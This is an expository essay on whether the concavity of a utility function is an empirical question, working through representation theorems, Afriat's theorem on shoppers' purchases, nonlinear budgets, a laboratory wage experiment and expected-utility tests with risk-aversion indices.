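# Whether the Shape of a Utility Function Is an Empirical Question

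## Utility functions, concavity and the argument that the question is empty

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option an agent has, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. The options may be sums of money, baskets of groceries or lottery tickets. A utility function is concave when each equal increase in a quantity, such as money, adds less utility than the one before, or at least no more. For money this sounds like common sense, since another 100 dollars makes more difference to someone who has 200 dollars than to someone who has 20,000.

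It is hard to tell whether an agent's utility function is concave, because a concave function and one of a very different shape often fit the same choices. Some economists have concluded that the question is empty. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) quotes Gilboa and Lapson, who wrote in 1995 that the usual idealisation of preferences as a perfect ranking makes properties such as concavity "meaningless".

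### Preferences and the formulas that represent them

An agent's preferences are its ranking of options, as shown by what it chooses or would choose. The ranking must cover every pair of options and be transitive, so an agent that finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, must find tea at least as good as water. A representation is a numerical formula that ranks options exactly as the preferences do. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, gives the condition for a utility function *u* that *y* is at least as desirable as *x* exactly when *u*(*y*) is at least as large as *u*(*x*).

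This definition doesn't require the agent to compute anything. Gilboa (2010) writes in *Questions in Decision Theory* that most economists would answer "not much" if asked what the utility function means. On that view, people are typically unaware of their utility functions, and the formula describes the behaviour of a black box.

For an agent that always prefers more money to less, two candidate formulas for the utility of a sum of zero or more are its square root and its square.

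| Sure sum | Square root | Gain on previous row | Square | Gain on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 25 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 625 | 625 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 2.07 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 75 | 8.66 | 1.59 | 5,625 | 3,125 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.34 | 10,000 | 4,375 |

Both formulas rise with the sum, so they rank every pair of sums the same way, and both represent the agent's preferences. But each further 25 adds less than the last to the square root and more than the last to the square, so the square root is concave and the square is convex. The agent's choices between sure sums will fit both formulas, however many sums it chooses between.

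### What a gamble adds

Suppose the same agent can have either 40 for sure or an even chance of 100 or 0. We cannot predict its choice just from knowing that it likes more money. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, adds the rule that the agent chooses the option with the highest total when the utility of each outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are summed.

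With the square root, the gamble scores half of 10, which is 5, and the sure 40 scores about 6.3, so the agent takes the 40. With the square, the gamble scores half of 10,000, which is 5,000, and the sure 40 scores 1,600, so the agent gambles. The two formulas lead to different choices here even though they always rank sure sums in the same order.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. For a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, and so 50 on average, an agent that averages square roots has a certainty equivalent of 25, because the average square root is 5 and the square root of 25 is also 5. For an agent that averages squares, it is about 71. An agent is risk averse if it prefers a gamble's average payoff for sure to the gamble itself. Risk aversion is therefore a property of choices, and an observer can look for it without writing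 down a formula. Concavity is a proposed explanation of such choices. According to the lecture notes *Decisions under risk*, the easiest explanation for why a person turns down an even bet to win or lose the same amount is that the utility of money grows by less than the money does, so the loss would take away more utility than the win would add.

One choice does not always show whether an agent is risk averse. An agent that takes a sure 40 over the gamble must be risk averse, provided it likes more money, because it would also take a sure 50 over the gamble. An agent that takes the gamble over a sure 40 might still be risk averse. If it ranks options by the average of the payoff raised to the power 0.8, a slightly concave function, its certainty equivalent for the gamble is about 42, so it will prefer the gamble to a sure 40 but a sure 50 to the gamble.

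### Two uniqueness results

*What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) describes representation theorems, which link a decision rule stated in theoretical terms, such as "maximise utility", to conditions on data that someone could presumably observe. Such a theorem typically also states how far the data determine the rule's formula, and two of these statements are classics.

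For choices among sure options, the utility function is unique up to any increasing transformation (the standard reference is Debreu 1954). Any rule that keeps larger numbers larger turns one representation of the preferences into another, and all representations of the same preferences are related in this way. For example, the square root and the square of a sum of money rank sums in the same order, because the square is the fourth power of the square root, and raising non-negative numbers to the fourth power preserves their order.

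Under the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944, a person's ranking of gambles matches the ranking by the probability-weighted average of some function, which economists call the vNM utility. The only changes to this function that preserve the ranking of all gambles are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For example, 3√x + 7 ranks every gamble as √x does, but x² ranks some gambles differently.

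An agent's vNM utilities differ only in their zero and unit, and changing these cannot turn a concave function into a convex one, so if one is concave, they all are. A feature is identified when it is the same in every representation of the allowed form that fits the data. Rankings of gambles therefore identify the concavity of vNM utility, but rankings of sure sums do not.

The words "of the allowed form" restrict the von Neumann–Morgenstern result to formulas that average utilities as they stand. Suppose an agent's choices among gambles fit averaged square roots perfectly. An observer can still credit the agent with the squared function if he also changes the rule, taking the fourth root of each utility before averaging. The fourth root of the square is the square root, so his formula yields the same choice every time, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern result does not exclude it.

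### The argument in steps

The case for saying that the question has no content now fits in four lines.

1. Two representations fit the agent's choices equally well.
2. One of them is concave and the other is not.
3. Choices are the only evidence about the agent's utility.
4. Therefore the concavity of the agent's utility is no fact about the agent.

Accepting this conclusion creates a problem for welfare analysis. Gilboa observes that economists who read almost nothing into utility still use it to define Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and treat that state as a goal of policy. This use causes little trouble, since a ranking is enough to tell whether a person gains or loses. Adding up utilities across people, however, makes the result depend on the shape of the function. Suppose two people have the same utility function and 100 to share, and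 a planner wants to maximise the sum of their utilities. If utility is the square root of the amount each receives, an equal split yields 14.1 and giving everything to one person yields 10. If utility is the square of the amount, the equal split yields 5,000 and giving everything to one person yields 10,000. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) holds that concavity has a decisive influence on the ethical principle in welfare analysis. If concavity is not a fact about the two people, the conclusions the planner draws from it are not facts about them either.

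Each step is open to dispute. Two formulas that differ in shape contradict each other only if they describe the same quantity, and they may not. One might be a vNM utility and the other a riskless value function, which is supposed to measure how much sure amounts are worth to the agent, apart from any attitude to risk. An agent who values every dollar equally but hates uncertainty could have a concave vNM utility and a linear value function. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, imagine a psychologist who associates "true" risk aversion with things like fear, and who says that the curvature economists call risk aversion is really the diminishing usefulness of money. The psychologist and the economist can agree on every number and still mean different things by "risk aversion".

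The premise that choices are the only evidence is common in teaching. In the lecture slides *Decisions and Market*, Vartiainen tells students that an agent's behaviour is the only thing about it that can be observed, even in principle, and that utility cannot be observed. But economists who distrust other evidence usually have more modest reasons. Gilboa and colleagues mention doubts about whether self-reports are valid and whether they bear on real economic choices. Those doubts are reasons to give self-reports little weight rather than none.

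Dekel and Lipman argue for using data other than choices. If a model makes one feature of a written offer decisive, and recordings of eye movements show that people never look at that feature, that is evidence against the model whatever the people chose. But if someone could measure utility directly, and the measurements favoured an awkward representation over a convenient one with the same implications for choice, Dekel and Lipman would keep the convenient one because it yields useful theorems. This is advice about which model to work with, and one can follow it while believing that the measurements found something real.

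An opponent can grant the first three steps and still reject the fourth, which also requires the premise that a claim states no fact if no evidence could bear on it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is the right test of meaning. The conclusion is also too broad, because whether an agent's preferences have any concave representation at all doesn't depend on which formula we choose to represent them. The answer is trivially yes for sums of money received with certainty, but it can be no for baskets of several goods. Rockafellar lists attempts since 1949 to identify which preferences have a concave representation.

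Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, starts from sets of utility functions instead of a ranking, and orders assumptions by how much measurement they require. Concavity requires more than a ranking but less than a scale that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

### Three strengths of equivalence

Only the first step remains, and it is incomplete until someone specifies the choices. Two representations are observationally equivalent when no observation of a stated kind can distinguish them, so a claim of equivalence can be weak or very strong depending on the kind of observation.

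The weakest version of the argument applies only to the data already collected. An observer who has only seen an agent take the gamble over a sure 40 cannot tell whether the agent's utility function is the square or the power 0.8. Offering a sure 50 would separate them. The same ambiguity can remain with much more data. *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* (2023) considers finite sets of choices in which investors hold non-diversified positions. If a strictly risk-averse agent whose beliefs rule out no state of the world could have made those choices, then risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents with the same beliefs could have made them too. Afriat's theorem gives a similar result for a shopper's purchases, which a concave utility function fits whenever any reasonable one does. In such cases, observing more could in principle resolve the ambiguity.

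A stronger claim is that two representations agree on all data of one kind. Square-root and square utility functions, for example, predict the same choices among sure sums, so no number of those choices can reveal the function's shape. Only a different kind of observation, such as a choice involving a gamble, can help.

No one ever has all the data of a given kind. Gilboa and colleagues note that consumer theory assumes an answer for every combination of prices, including a car at $10 with gasoline at $5,000 a gallon. A uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that estimates will converge on the right function as data accumulate. *Recovering utility* (2023) points out that even where the representation is unique, a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger finite sets of choices without approaching the function that generated them. For payments that depend on how events turn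 out, the paper shows that a basic monotonicity requirement (roughly, that more money is better) removes the problem.

What counts as one kind of data is debatable. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that real choices contain more than a ranking, because people cannot perceive very small differences. Someone may be unable to tell 100 from 101, or 101 from 102, and still prefer 102 to 100. Suppose an agent can just distinguish 26 from 25, but at 100 notices nothing smaller than a step to 102. On the square-root scale, both steps measure about 0.1. On the squared scale, they measure 51 and 404. If every just-noticeable step must have the same size in utility, these choices rule out the squared scale without any gambles. Gilboa and Lapson thought that talk of concavity could regain its meaning this way. But the argument depends on the assumption of equal steps,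 and an observer who lets the just-noticeable step in utility vary with the sum can keep the squared scale.

The strongest claim, that two representations agree on every possible choice, is easy to make too soon. Dekel and Lipman describe an agent that bets on two states of the world. On one description, it thinks the first state has probability 1/4 and the second 3/4, and it values money at face value in both. On the other, it thinks the states are equally likely, but values money at half its face value in the first and one and a half times its face value in the second. The two descriptions agree on every bet of this form. For example, a bet that pays 2 in the second state and nothing in the first has an expected utility of 1.5 on both. But suppose the agent will receive 1 in either state and can pay to make the second state more likely. If each description carried over unchanged to this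 choice, the agent would pay nothing on the first description and something on the second.

The observer who insists on fourth roots, by contrast, is using the averaged square root formula written in another way, so no offer could make an agent choose differently under one version than under the other. Only evidence other than choices could favour either version, and without such evidence, preferring one is a convention.

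## A shopper's purchases at market prices

Suppose an observer has a shopper's receipts, which list the quantities she bought and the prices she faced. On each trip, she could have bought any other bundle that cost no more, and each unit of a good cost the same however many she bought. The observer wants to know whether the shopper's utility function is concave. Concavity requires that a bundle halfway between two others have at least the average of their utilities, and that any other mixture of the two have at least the correspondingly weighted average.

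In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of a shopper's purchases is consistent with any stable preferences, other than not caring what she gets, then it is also consistent with a concave utility function.

### What receipts can rule out

That exception is necessary. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything, so a constant utility function fits any set of purchases. Economists therefore assume local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Under this assumption, a shopper who buys one bundle when another was strictly cheaper must prefer the one she bought, since she could otherwise have used the money left over to buy something slightly better than the cheaper one.

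With this assumption, a shopper's purchases can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose she buys four units of the first good and one of the second, written (4,1), at prices of 1 and 2. This costs her 6, when (1,2) would have cost 5. Later she buys (1,2) at prices of 1 and 4, which costs her 9, when (4,1) would have cost 8. She has bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, so no non-satiated preference fits both purchases.

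Contradictions can also arise across longer chains of purchases, and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all of them. If the shopper bought each bundle in a chain when the next one cost no more, GARP requires that she did not buy the last bundle when the first was strictly cheaper.

Afriat's theorem is that, for any finite set of purchases at fixed prices, these four conditions hold together or fail together:

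1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *v*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase *t*, such that *v*ₛ ≤ *v*ₜ + λₜ*p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases.

In the third condition, *x*ₜ is the bundle the shopper bought, *p*ₜ is the list of prices, and *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how much more bundle *s* would have cost than bundle *t* at the prices of purchase *t*. The inequalities in this condition are called the Afriat inequalities. We can read *v*ₜ as the utility of bundle *t* and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of spending. The right-hand side is then an estimate of the utility of bundle *s* based only on purchase *t*, assuming that every further unit of spending adds the same utility. The inequality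 requires that this estimate never be too low. Concave functions meet this requirement because a line tangent to a concave curve never falls below it.

Surprisingly, the first condition implies the fourth. The observer assumed only that the shopper has some preference and is never satiated, and this is enough to guarantee a concave utility function.

### Three purchases worked through

*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) proves the theorem in a way that shows where the concavity comes from, and illustrates the proof with three purchases.

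| Bundle bought | Prices | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (2,2) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (2,2) | 2 and 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| (2,1) | 2 and 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The shopper bought (4,1) when she could have afforded either (2,2) or (2,1) instead. She bought (2,2) when she could afford (2,1) but not (4,1), and (2,1) when she could afford neither of the others. So her purchases fit a preference that ranks (4,1) first, (2,2) second and (2,1) last.

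Polisson and Renou assign these bundles utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, and multipliers λ of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Each purchase then supplies a formula for estimating the utility of any bundle (*x*,*y*):

- from (4,1): 3/4 + (*x* + 2*y* − 6)/8, which simplifies to (*x* + 2*y*)/8
- from (2,2): 1/2 + (2*x* + 2*y* − 8)/4, which simplifies to (*x* + *y* − 3)/2
- from (2,1): 0 + (2*x* + *y* − 5)/2

The utility function *v*(*x*,*y*) is whichever of the three estimates is smallest.

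| Bundle | (*x* + 2*y*)/8 | (*x* + *y* − 3)/2 | (2*x* + *y* − 5)/2 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | 3/4 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| (2,2) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2,1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the utilities we started from, so no estimate is too low and the Afriat inequalities hold.

We still have to check that the shopper bought the best bundle she could afford each time. At prices of 1 and 2 she had 6 to spend, so *x* + 2*y* is at most 6 for every affordable bundle, and the estimate from (4,1) is at most 3/4. Since *v* is the smallest estimate, it is also at most 3/4, the utility of (4,1). At prices of 2 and 2, *x* + *y* is at most 4, so *v* is at most 1/2, the utility of (2,2). At prices of 2 and 1, 2*x* + *y* is at most 5, so *v* is at most 0, the utility of (2,1).

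The function is also concave. Halfway between two bundles, each of the three formulas equals the average of its values at those bundles. Each of these averages is at least the average of the smallest values at the two bundles, so the smallest of the three averages is too.

### Why concavity costs nothing here

Raising 16 to the power *v* gives a new utility function. It ranks all bundles as before because the transformation is increasing, but the utilities of (4,1), (2,2) and (2,1) become 8, 4 and 1. The bundle (3,1) lies halfway between (4,1) and (2,1). Its utility is 1/2 under *v*, so it is 4 under the new function. This is less than 4.5, the average of 8 and 1, so the new function is not concave.

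No concave function with the utilities 8, 4 and 1 fits the purchases. At prices of 2 and 2, the bundle (3,1) costs 8, which is what the shopper spent on (2,2), so the utility of (2,2) must be at least that of (3,1). But under a concave function, (3,1) would have a utility of at least 4.5, and (2,2) has only 4. To get a concave function, the observer must choose utilities that rise no more from (2,2) to (4,1) than from (2,1) to (2,2). Polisson and Renou's utilities meet this condition, rising by 1/4 and 1/2 respectively.

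He can always make such a choice because the purchases depend only on the order of the utilities. In Polisson and Renou's general recipe, each step up the ranking is a fixed fraction of the step below it, and the fraction is small enough to meet the strictest requirement from any purchase. A finite set of purchases always has a strictest requirement, but with infinitely many purchases the requirements might tighten without limit, and then no fraction would be small enough. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Reny proved in 2015 that GARP is still enough for an increasing utility function with infinitely many observations, but an increasing function need not be concave.

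So the theorem is no evidence that shoppers have diminishing marginal utility. The concavity comes from the step sizes the observer chose. He could not choose them this freely with gambles, because probability-weighted averaging fixes their relative sizes.

### Dents that market prices hide

The functions *v* and 16 to the power *v* agree on every choice the shopper could face, in a market or anywhere else. Afriat's theorem also covers a different kind of failure, in which two shoppers with different preferences always choose alike in a market but would sometimes choose differently elsewhere.

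Preferences are convex when a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. (The word is unfortunate, because concave utility functions guarantee convex preferences and convex ones do not.) Economists draw preferences as indifference curves, each joining bundles that the shopper finds equally good. If her preferences are not convex, some of these curves have a dent, where a mixture of two equally good bundles is worse than both.

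A shopper whose utility is *x*² + *y*² finds (8,0) and (0,8) equally good, with a utility of 64 each, but finds (4,4) worse, with a utility of 32. No relabelling of these utilities can make the function concave. Any function that represents her preferences must have equal values at (8,0) and (0,8) and a lower value halfway between them, whereas a concave function's value there would be at least as high.

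Her purchases, however, all fit the utility function *x* + *y*, which is linear and therefore concave. When one good is cheaper, she spends all her money on it, as would a shopper whose utility is *x* + *y*. When the prices are equal, she buys only one of the goods. The other shopper could make the same choice, because every way of spending the money gives that shopper the same utility. An observer therefore couldn't rule out *x* + *y* even after seeing her purchases at all possible prices.

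The match does not fully hold in the other direction, because a shopper with utility *x* + *y* might buy (4,4) at equal prices, which would rule out *x*² + *y*². Market purchases can therefore show that a shopper lacks this dent, but never that she has it.

Suppose instead that both shoppers choose from only three bundles, (8,0), (0,8) and (5,5), and cannot trade afterwards. A single choice by each is then enough to tell them apart. The first formula gives 64, 64 and 50, so the first shopper takes (8,0) or (0,8). The second gives 8, 8 and 10, so the second shopper takes (5,5).

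No shopper faces this choice at fixed prices. Anyone who can afford (5,5) can also afford ten units of whichever good is cheaper, or of either if the prices are equal, and the first shopper prefers those ten units, at 100, to (5,5), at 50. A shopper with a straight budget line never buys a bundle in a dent in her indifference curves, because she does better on one side of it or the other, so her purchases do not reveal the dent. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950, in a passage that Polisson and Renou quote, that such points "are shrouded in eternal darkness". Erwin Diewert drew the same conclusion from Afriat's theorem in 1973. The conclusion depends on the budget line being straight, and many real budget lines are not.

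### Budgets with limits and taxes

Rationing alone can make a budget constraint nonlinear. In one week a shopper has 10 to spend, flour costs 2 and milk costs 1, and the shop limits each customer to three units of milk. She buys four units of flour and two of milk. The next week she again has 10, but flour costs 1, milk costs 2, and the limit of three applies to flour instead. She buys two units of flour and four of milk.

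These purchases don't violate GARP, because the limits kept her from buying either week's bundle in the other week. But in either week she could have bought three of each for 9 and had 1 left to spend on more. If she always wants more, she must prefer both (4,2) and (2,4) to (3,3). Since (3,3) lies halfway between them, no concave utility function fits her choices.

The shopper is not irrational either. For example, a cook may have one recipe that needs four units of flour and two of milk per batch, and another that needs two of flour and four of milk. She wants to make the largest possible batch of a single dish. With three units of each ingredient, she can make only three quarters of a batch of either dish, so she does better to shop for one recipe at a time.

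Forges and Minelli (2006) turn this reasoning into a general test in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*. They first show that, for a wide class of bent and curved budgets, purchases fit an increasing utility function exactly when they satisfy a version of GARP. To test for concavity, they take budgets that bulge outwards and replace the edge of each with the straight line that touches it at the chosen bundle. If preferences are convex, nothing below that line can be better than what the person chose. The purchases fit a concave function exactly when they satisfy GARP with these straightened budgets. In the flour and milk example, straightening the budgets means dropping the limits. Each week's bundle then costs only 8 in the other week, so the two purchases violate GARP.

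Forges and Minelli also describe a budget with two corners, from which a person may take either of two bundles or anything smaller. Someone who always wants more will choose one of the two full bundles. An observer who knew every bundle she would be willing to take from every such budget would know her whole ranking, including any dents in her indifference curves, but could still represent that ranking with different utility numbers.

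Tax systems produce budgets that bend inwards, and Forges and Minelli's straight-line test doesn't cover these. *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2014) extends the test to any budget made up of finitely many convex pieces with flat sides, and reduces it to linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Its example is a single worker in Belgium who could earn €4,000 a month before tax and who trades income against leisure. Social contributions take 6.04 per cent of pay, and income tax rises through five brackets from 25 to 50 per cent. The guaranteed minimum income of €817.26 is higher than any take-home pay in the two lowest brackets, so the budget bends inwards.

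Cherchye and colleagues then ask what an observer could predict if a tax reform replaced a kinked stretch of the budget with a straight one. Part of the new line lies inside the old budget, and if the worker was already choosing the best option available, she will not move to that part. If her preferences are also convex, she will not jump across it to the far side either. Whether preferences are convex therefore affects forecasts of how many hours people will work, and a jump after a reform would be evidence that they are not.

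### An experiment with wages

Castillo and Freer (2022), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, tested for convexity in a laboratory. They recruited 65 undergraduates at Texas A&M University to copy tables from Peru's 1876 census into a grid. After a practice round, each student chose one contract from each of 20 menus. Every menu had ten contracts, for one to ten tasks. On one menu, one task paid $5.39, two paid $9.81 and ten paid $22.42. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random, and the student completed the contract she had chosen from it and received the pay.

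We can treat money and freedom from work as the two goods. On the menu just described, the second task adds $4.42 to a student's pay and the tenth adds only 59 cents, so the budget is curved and the choices can reveal a dent.

Only 11 students made choices that fitted utility maximisation exactly, and all 11 had picked the same number of tasks on every menu, a pattern that fits every theory in the study. Castillo and Freer therefore allowed for mistakes. For each student, they found the largest share of the 20 choices that fitted a given theory, and compared it with the shares for simulated students, whose random choices had the same frequencies as the real students' choices. For convexity, they compared the real students only with simulated students who had passed the test of utility maximisation by chance.

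At the 5 per cent level, 50 of the 65 students (77 per cent) passed the test of utility maximisation, and 41 of those 50 (82 per cent) also passed the test of convexity. At the stricter 1 per cent level, 33 of the 65 passed the first test, and 24 of those 33 also passed the second.

For most of the students who seemed to be maximising anything, then, choices fitted convex preferences well on a test that could have rejected them. The nine students whose choices failed the test at the 5 per cent level are weaker evidence of non-convex preferences than the flour and milk example might suggest. Adding convexity to maximisation lowered the average share of choices that fitted only from 0.77 to 0.74. Contracts also came in whole numbers of tasks, so the slope of the budget at a student's choice is an approximation.

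The students' choices fit convexity less well when it was combined with another common assumption, that preferences are quasilinear. Preferences are quasilinear when utility is money plus some function of the other good (here, free time), so an extra dollar always adds the same amount of utility. Of the 50 students who passed the test of maximisation, 43 also passed the test for quasilinear preferences. Only 24 of those 43 (56 per cent) passed when Castillo and Freer also required the function of free time to be concave.

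Once utility has to be quasilinear, the observer can no longer shrink its steps at will, because each step has a fixed dollar value. Concavity then means that each further task must pay at least as much as the one before to be worth doing. According to Castillo and Freer, linear budgets would not test even this claim, but nonlinear wages do.

### Convex preferences with no concave function

The experiment tested whether preferences are convex, which is a slightly weaker property than having a concave utility function. Preferences are convex when the utility function is quasi-concave, meaning that whenever two bundles both have at least a given utility, every mixture of them does too.

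The product *xy* is quasi-concave but not concave. It gives (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) the values 1, 4 and 9, and a concave function would give the middle bundle at least the average of the other two values, which is 5. The square root of *xy* ranks all bundles the same way and is concave. Relabelling utilities while preserving their order can therefore create or destroy concavity. It can't affect quasi-concavity, which depends only on how the bundles are ranked and so is a property of the preferences themselves.

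This preference has a concave representation, but some convex preferences do not. For example, someone might rank glasses of fruit squash by strength alone, meaning the share of syrup in the glass. Mixing two drinks gives a strength between theirs, so a mixture is never worse than the weaker drink and her preferences are convex.

Suppose a concave function represented her preferences, which depend only on a drink's strength. Take a glass with 20 ml of syrup and 180 ml of water, which is 10 per cent syrup, and a sip with 1 ml of each, which is 50 per cent. The drink halfway between these bundles has 10.5 ml of syrup and 90.5 ml of water, a strength of about 10.4 per cent. By concavity, its utility is at least halfway from that of the weak drink to that of the strong one. Making the sip smaller brings the halfway drink as close to 10 per cent as we like, so even a tiny increase in strength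 above 10 per cent must close at least half of the utility gap. Repeating the argument from the new strength, another tiny increase must close at least half of the remaining gap, and so on without end. A drink of 11 per cent would then have at least the utility of one of 50 per cent, although she prefers the stronger drink.

Her indifference curves are straight lines that fan out from the empty glass. Close to the empty glass, a tiny change in the ingredients changes the strength a lot, while in a full glass the same change hardly matters. No single set of utilities can have steps that shrink fast enough in both cases. The result also holds when she likes both goods. If we count the water she leaves out of a one-litre jug as the second good, she wants more of both and the argument is unchanged.

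Preferences that have a concave representation are called concavifiable. Yakar Kannai worked out the conditions for this in 1977, but *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* describes them as too complicated to interpret in economic terms and hard to check, even mathematically, for a given preference.

Choices would not settle the matter in practice either. Cherchye and colleagues prove that any finite set of choices that fits a non-satiated quasi-concave function also fits a concave one, even when the budgets are not straight. The squash example shows why we should expect this, since the contradiction appears only after infinitely many steps, and some of the climb is left after any finite number. Whether a convex preference is concavifiable is a fact about the whole ranking, but no finite experiment of this kind could establish it.

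### Comparing improvements

An observer who knew how strongly the shopper feels about a change, as well as which bundles she prefers, could learn more about the shape of her utility function. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* revives a 1936 framework in which an agent compares improvements, judging, for example, that going from one loaf to two is a greater improvement than going from two to three. If these comparisons are suitably consistent and continuous, differences in the values of a utility function represent them, and that function is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. It is concave exactly when, for any two bundles, going from the first to the midpoint is at least as great an improvement as going from the midpoint to the second. The paper treats this condition as a general form of Gossen's first law, the nineteenth-century principle that each additional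 unit of a good gives less satisfaction.

Concavity requires only some of these comparisons. Suppose the shopper can compare only the two halves of a straight path between bundles, and always finds the first half at least as great an improvement as the second. She can't say whether a second loaf improves her life more than a first bottle of wine. The continuous functions that fit her judgments are exactly the concave ones that represent her ranking. For sums of money, these include the square root and the power 0.8, which differ in more than their zero and unit, but not the square.

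Mandler places concavity in this middle ground, between a bare ranking (ordinal utility) and a complete scale (cardinal utility). Concavity gives a reason for preferences to be convex. If a halfway bundle always has at least the average utility of the two bundles it lies between, it can never be worse than the worse of them. An economist who allows only rankings has to assume convexity outright.

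But even a claim that requires less measurement than a full scale requires some. Receipts don't show how a shopper compares one improvement with another, and neither do choices made in rationed shops or under curved wage schedules. Someone who accepts only choices between sure bundles as evidence can accept Mandler's ordering of assumptions and still object that Mandler has no evidence for anything above the bottom level.

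## Choices between gambles under expected utility

An observer who accepts choices between gambles as evidence can test whether an agent's utility function is concave, provided the agent follows expected utility theory. Such an agent ranks gambles by the average of its vNM utility *u*. Suppose we offer it either an even chance of *x* or *y*, or the average of the two for sure. It finds the sure sum at least as good exactly when

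*u*((*x* + *y*)/2) ≥ ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*).

This is also what concavity requires at the midpoint between *x* and *y*. Gambles on *x* and *y* with other probabilities give the condition at the other points between them. So an agent has a concave vNM utility if and only if it never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average payoff for sure. *u* is strictly concave if the agent always strictly prefers the sure payoff.

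One choice can therefore refute concavity. If an agent strictly prefers an even chance of 0 or 100 to a sure 50, no concave *u* fits, whatever else it chooses. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, mention that in 1948 Friedman and Savage used departures from concavity to explain observed behaviour. Friedman and Savage's function has both concave and convex stretches, so it allows the same person to buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

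### Measuring how concave a function is

The second derivative *u*″ measures how fast marginal utility changes, but it depends on the unit of utility. The functions √*x* and 3√*x* + 7 represent the same choices between gambles, yet the second has three times the second derivative of the first. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt removed the unit by dividing by the first derivative. The Arrow–Pratt index of absolute risk aversion is

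*A*(*x*) = −*u*″(*x*)/*u*′(*x*).

The index of absolute risk aversion is positive where marginal utility is falling and negative where marginal utility is rising. Multiplying it by *x* gives the index of relative risk aversion.

An agent will pay about ½σ²*A*(*x*) to avoid a small risk with mean zero and variance σ², where *A*(*x*) is the index. For √*x* the index is 1/(2*x*), which is 0.005 when the agent has 100. An even chance of winning or losing 10 has a variance of 100, so the agent should pay about 0.25 to avoid it (the exact figure is 0.251). An agent with 10,000 would pay only about 0.0025 to avoid the same bet.

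Two families of functions keep one of these indices constant:

- With constant absolute risk aversion, an agent pays the same amount to avoid a given bet however rich it is. If it is risk averse, its utility is 1 − e^(−*ax*), where *a* is the value of the index.
- With constant relative risk aversion, an agent pays the same share of its wealth to avoid a bet that puts a given share at stake. Its utility is a power of *x*, or the logarithm of *x* when the index is 1. The square root has an index of 1/2.

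Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, credit Pratt with showing that the only other function with these properties is the straight line, a limiting case of the first family.

Estimating the index is harder than testing for concavity. Analysts often learn the utility of only a few sums, and Gu and colleagues describe two popular ways of filling in the rest. One is to fit a curve from a family such as these, but the curve will generally miss some known points if the agent's utility lies outside the family. The other is to join the points with straight lines, but then the index is zero along every line and undefined at the corners. An analyst can reject concavity with only three points, if the middle one lies below the line joining the other two.

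### Certainty equivalents

However, the uniqueness of *u* holds only among formulas that average utilities, as Polisson and Renou also note. The observer who insisted on fourth roots used a formula outside that class, and economists routinely use another.

Suppose an agent ranks gambles by the average square root of the payoff. We can equally describe it as ranking gambles by their certainty equivalents, which are the squares of those averages. Squaring keeps larger numbers larger, so the two formulas give the same ranking. But the certainty equivalent of a sure sum *x* is *x* itself, so the second formula is linear in sure sums. We can construct such a formula for any agent that follows expected utility theory, provided its vNM utility is continuous and increasing.

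Measuring a gamble by its certainty equivalent instead of its average square root moves the curvature from money to probability. Consider a gamble that pays 100 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Its average square root is 10*p*, and its certainty equivalent is 100*p*². Doubling the chance of winning therefore doubles the average square root but quadruples the certainty equivalent.

The statement "this agent's utility of money is concave" is shorthand for the claim that the agent ranks gambles by the average of some function, and that this function is concave. Both parts are about choices. An observer who prefers certainty equivalents can express the second part by saying that no gamble's certainty equivalent exceeds its average payoff, and he doesn't disagree about the agent with an observer who uses utility. If either observer adds that each further dollar is worth less to the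 agent than the last, he is making a claim about a riskless value function, which choices between gambles do not settle without further assumptions.

### Two purchases that no concave function fits

Real observers see only finitely many choices. Concavity could not be tested on a shopper's receipts, but it can be tested on a finite set of choices between gambles, as a small example shows.

An investor can buy tickets on a fair coin. Each heads ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and each tails ticket pays 1 if it lands tails. One day both kinds cost 1, and she spends 60 on 60 heads tickets. Another day heads tickets cost 2 and tails tickets cost 3, and she spends 60 on 12 of each.

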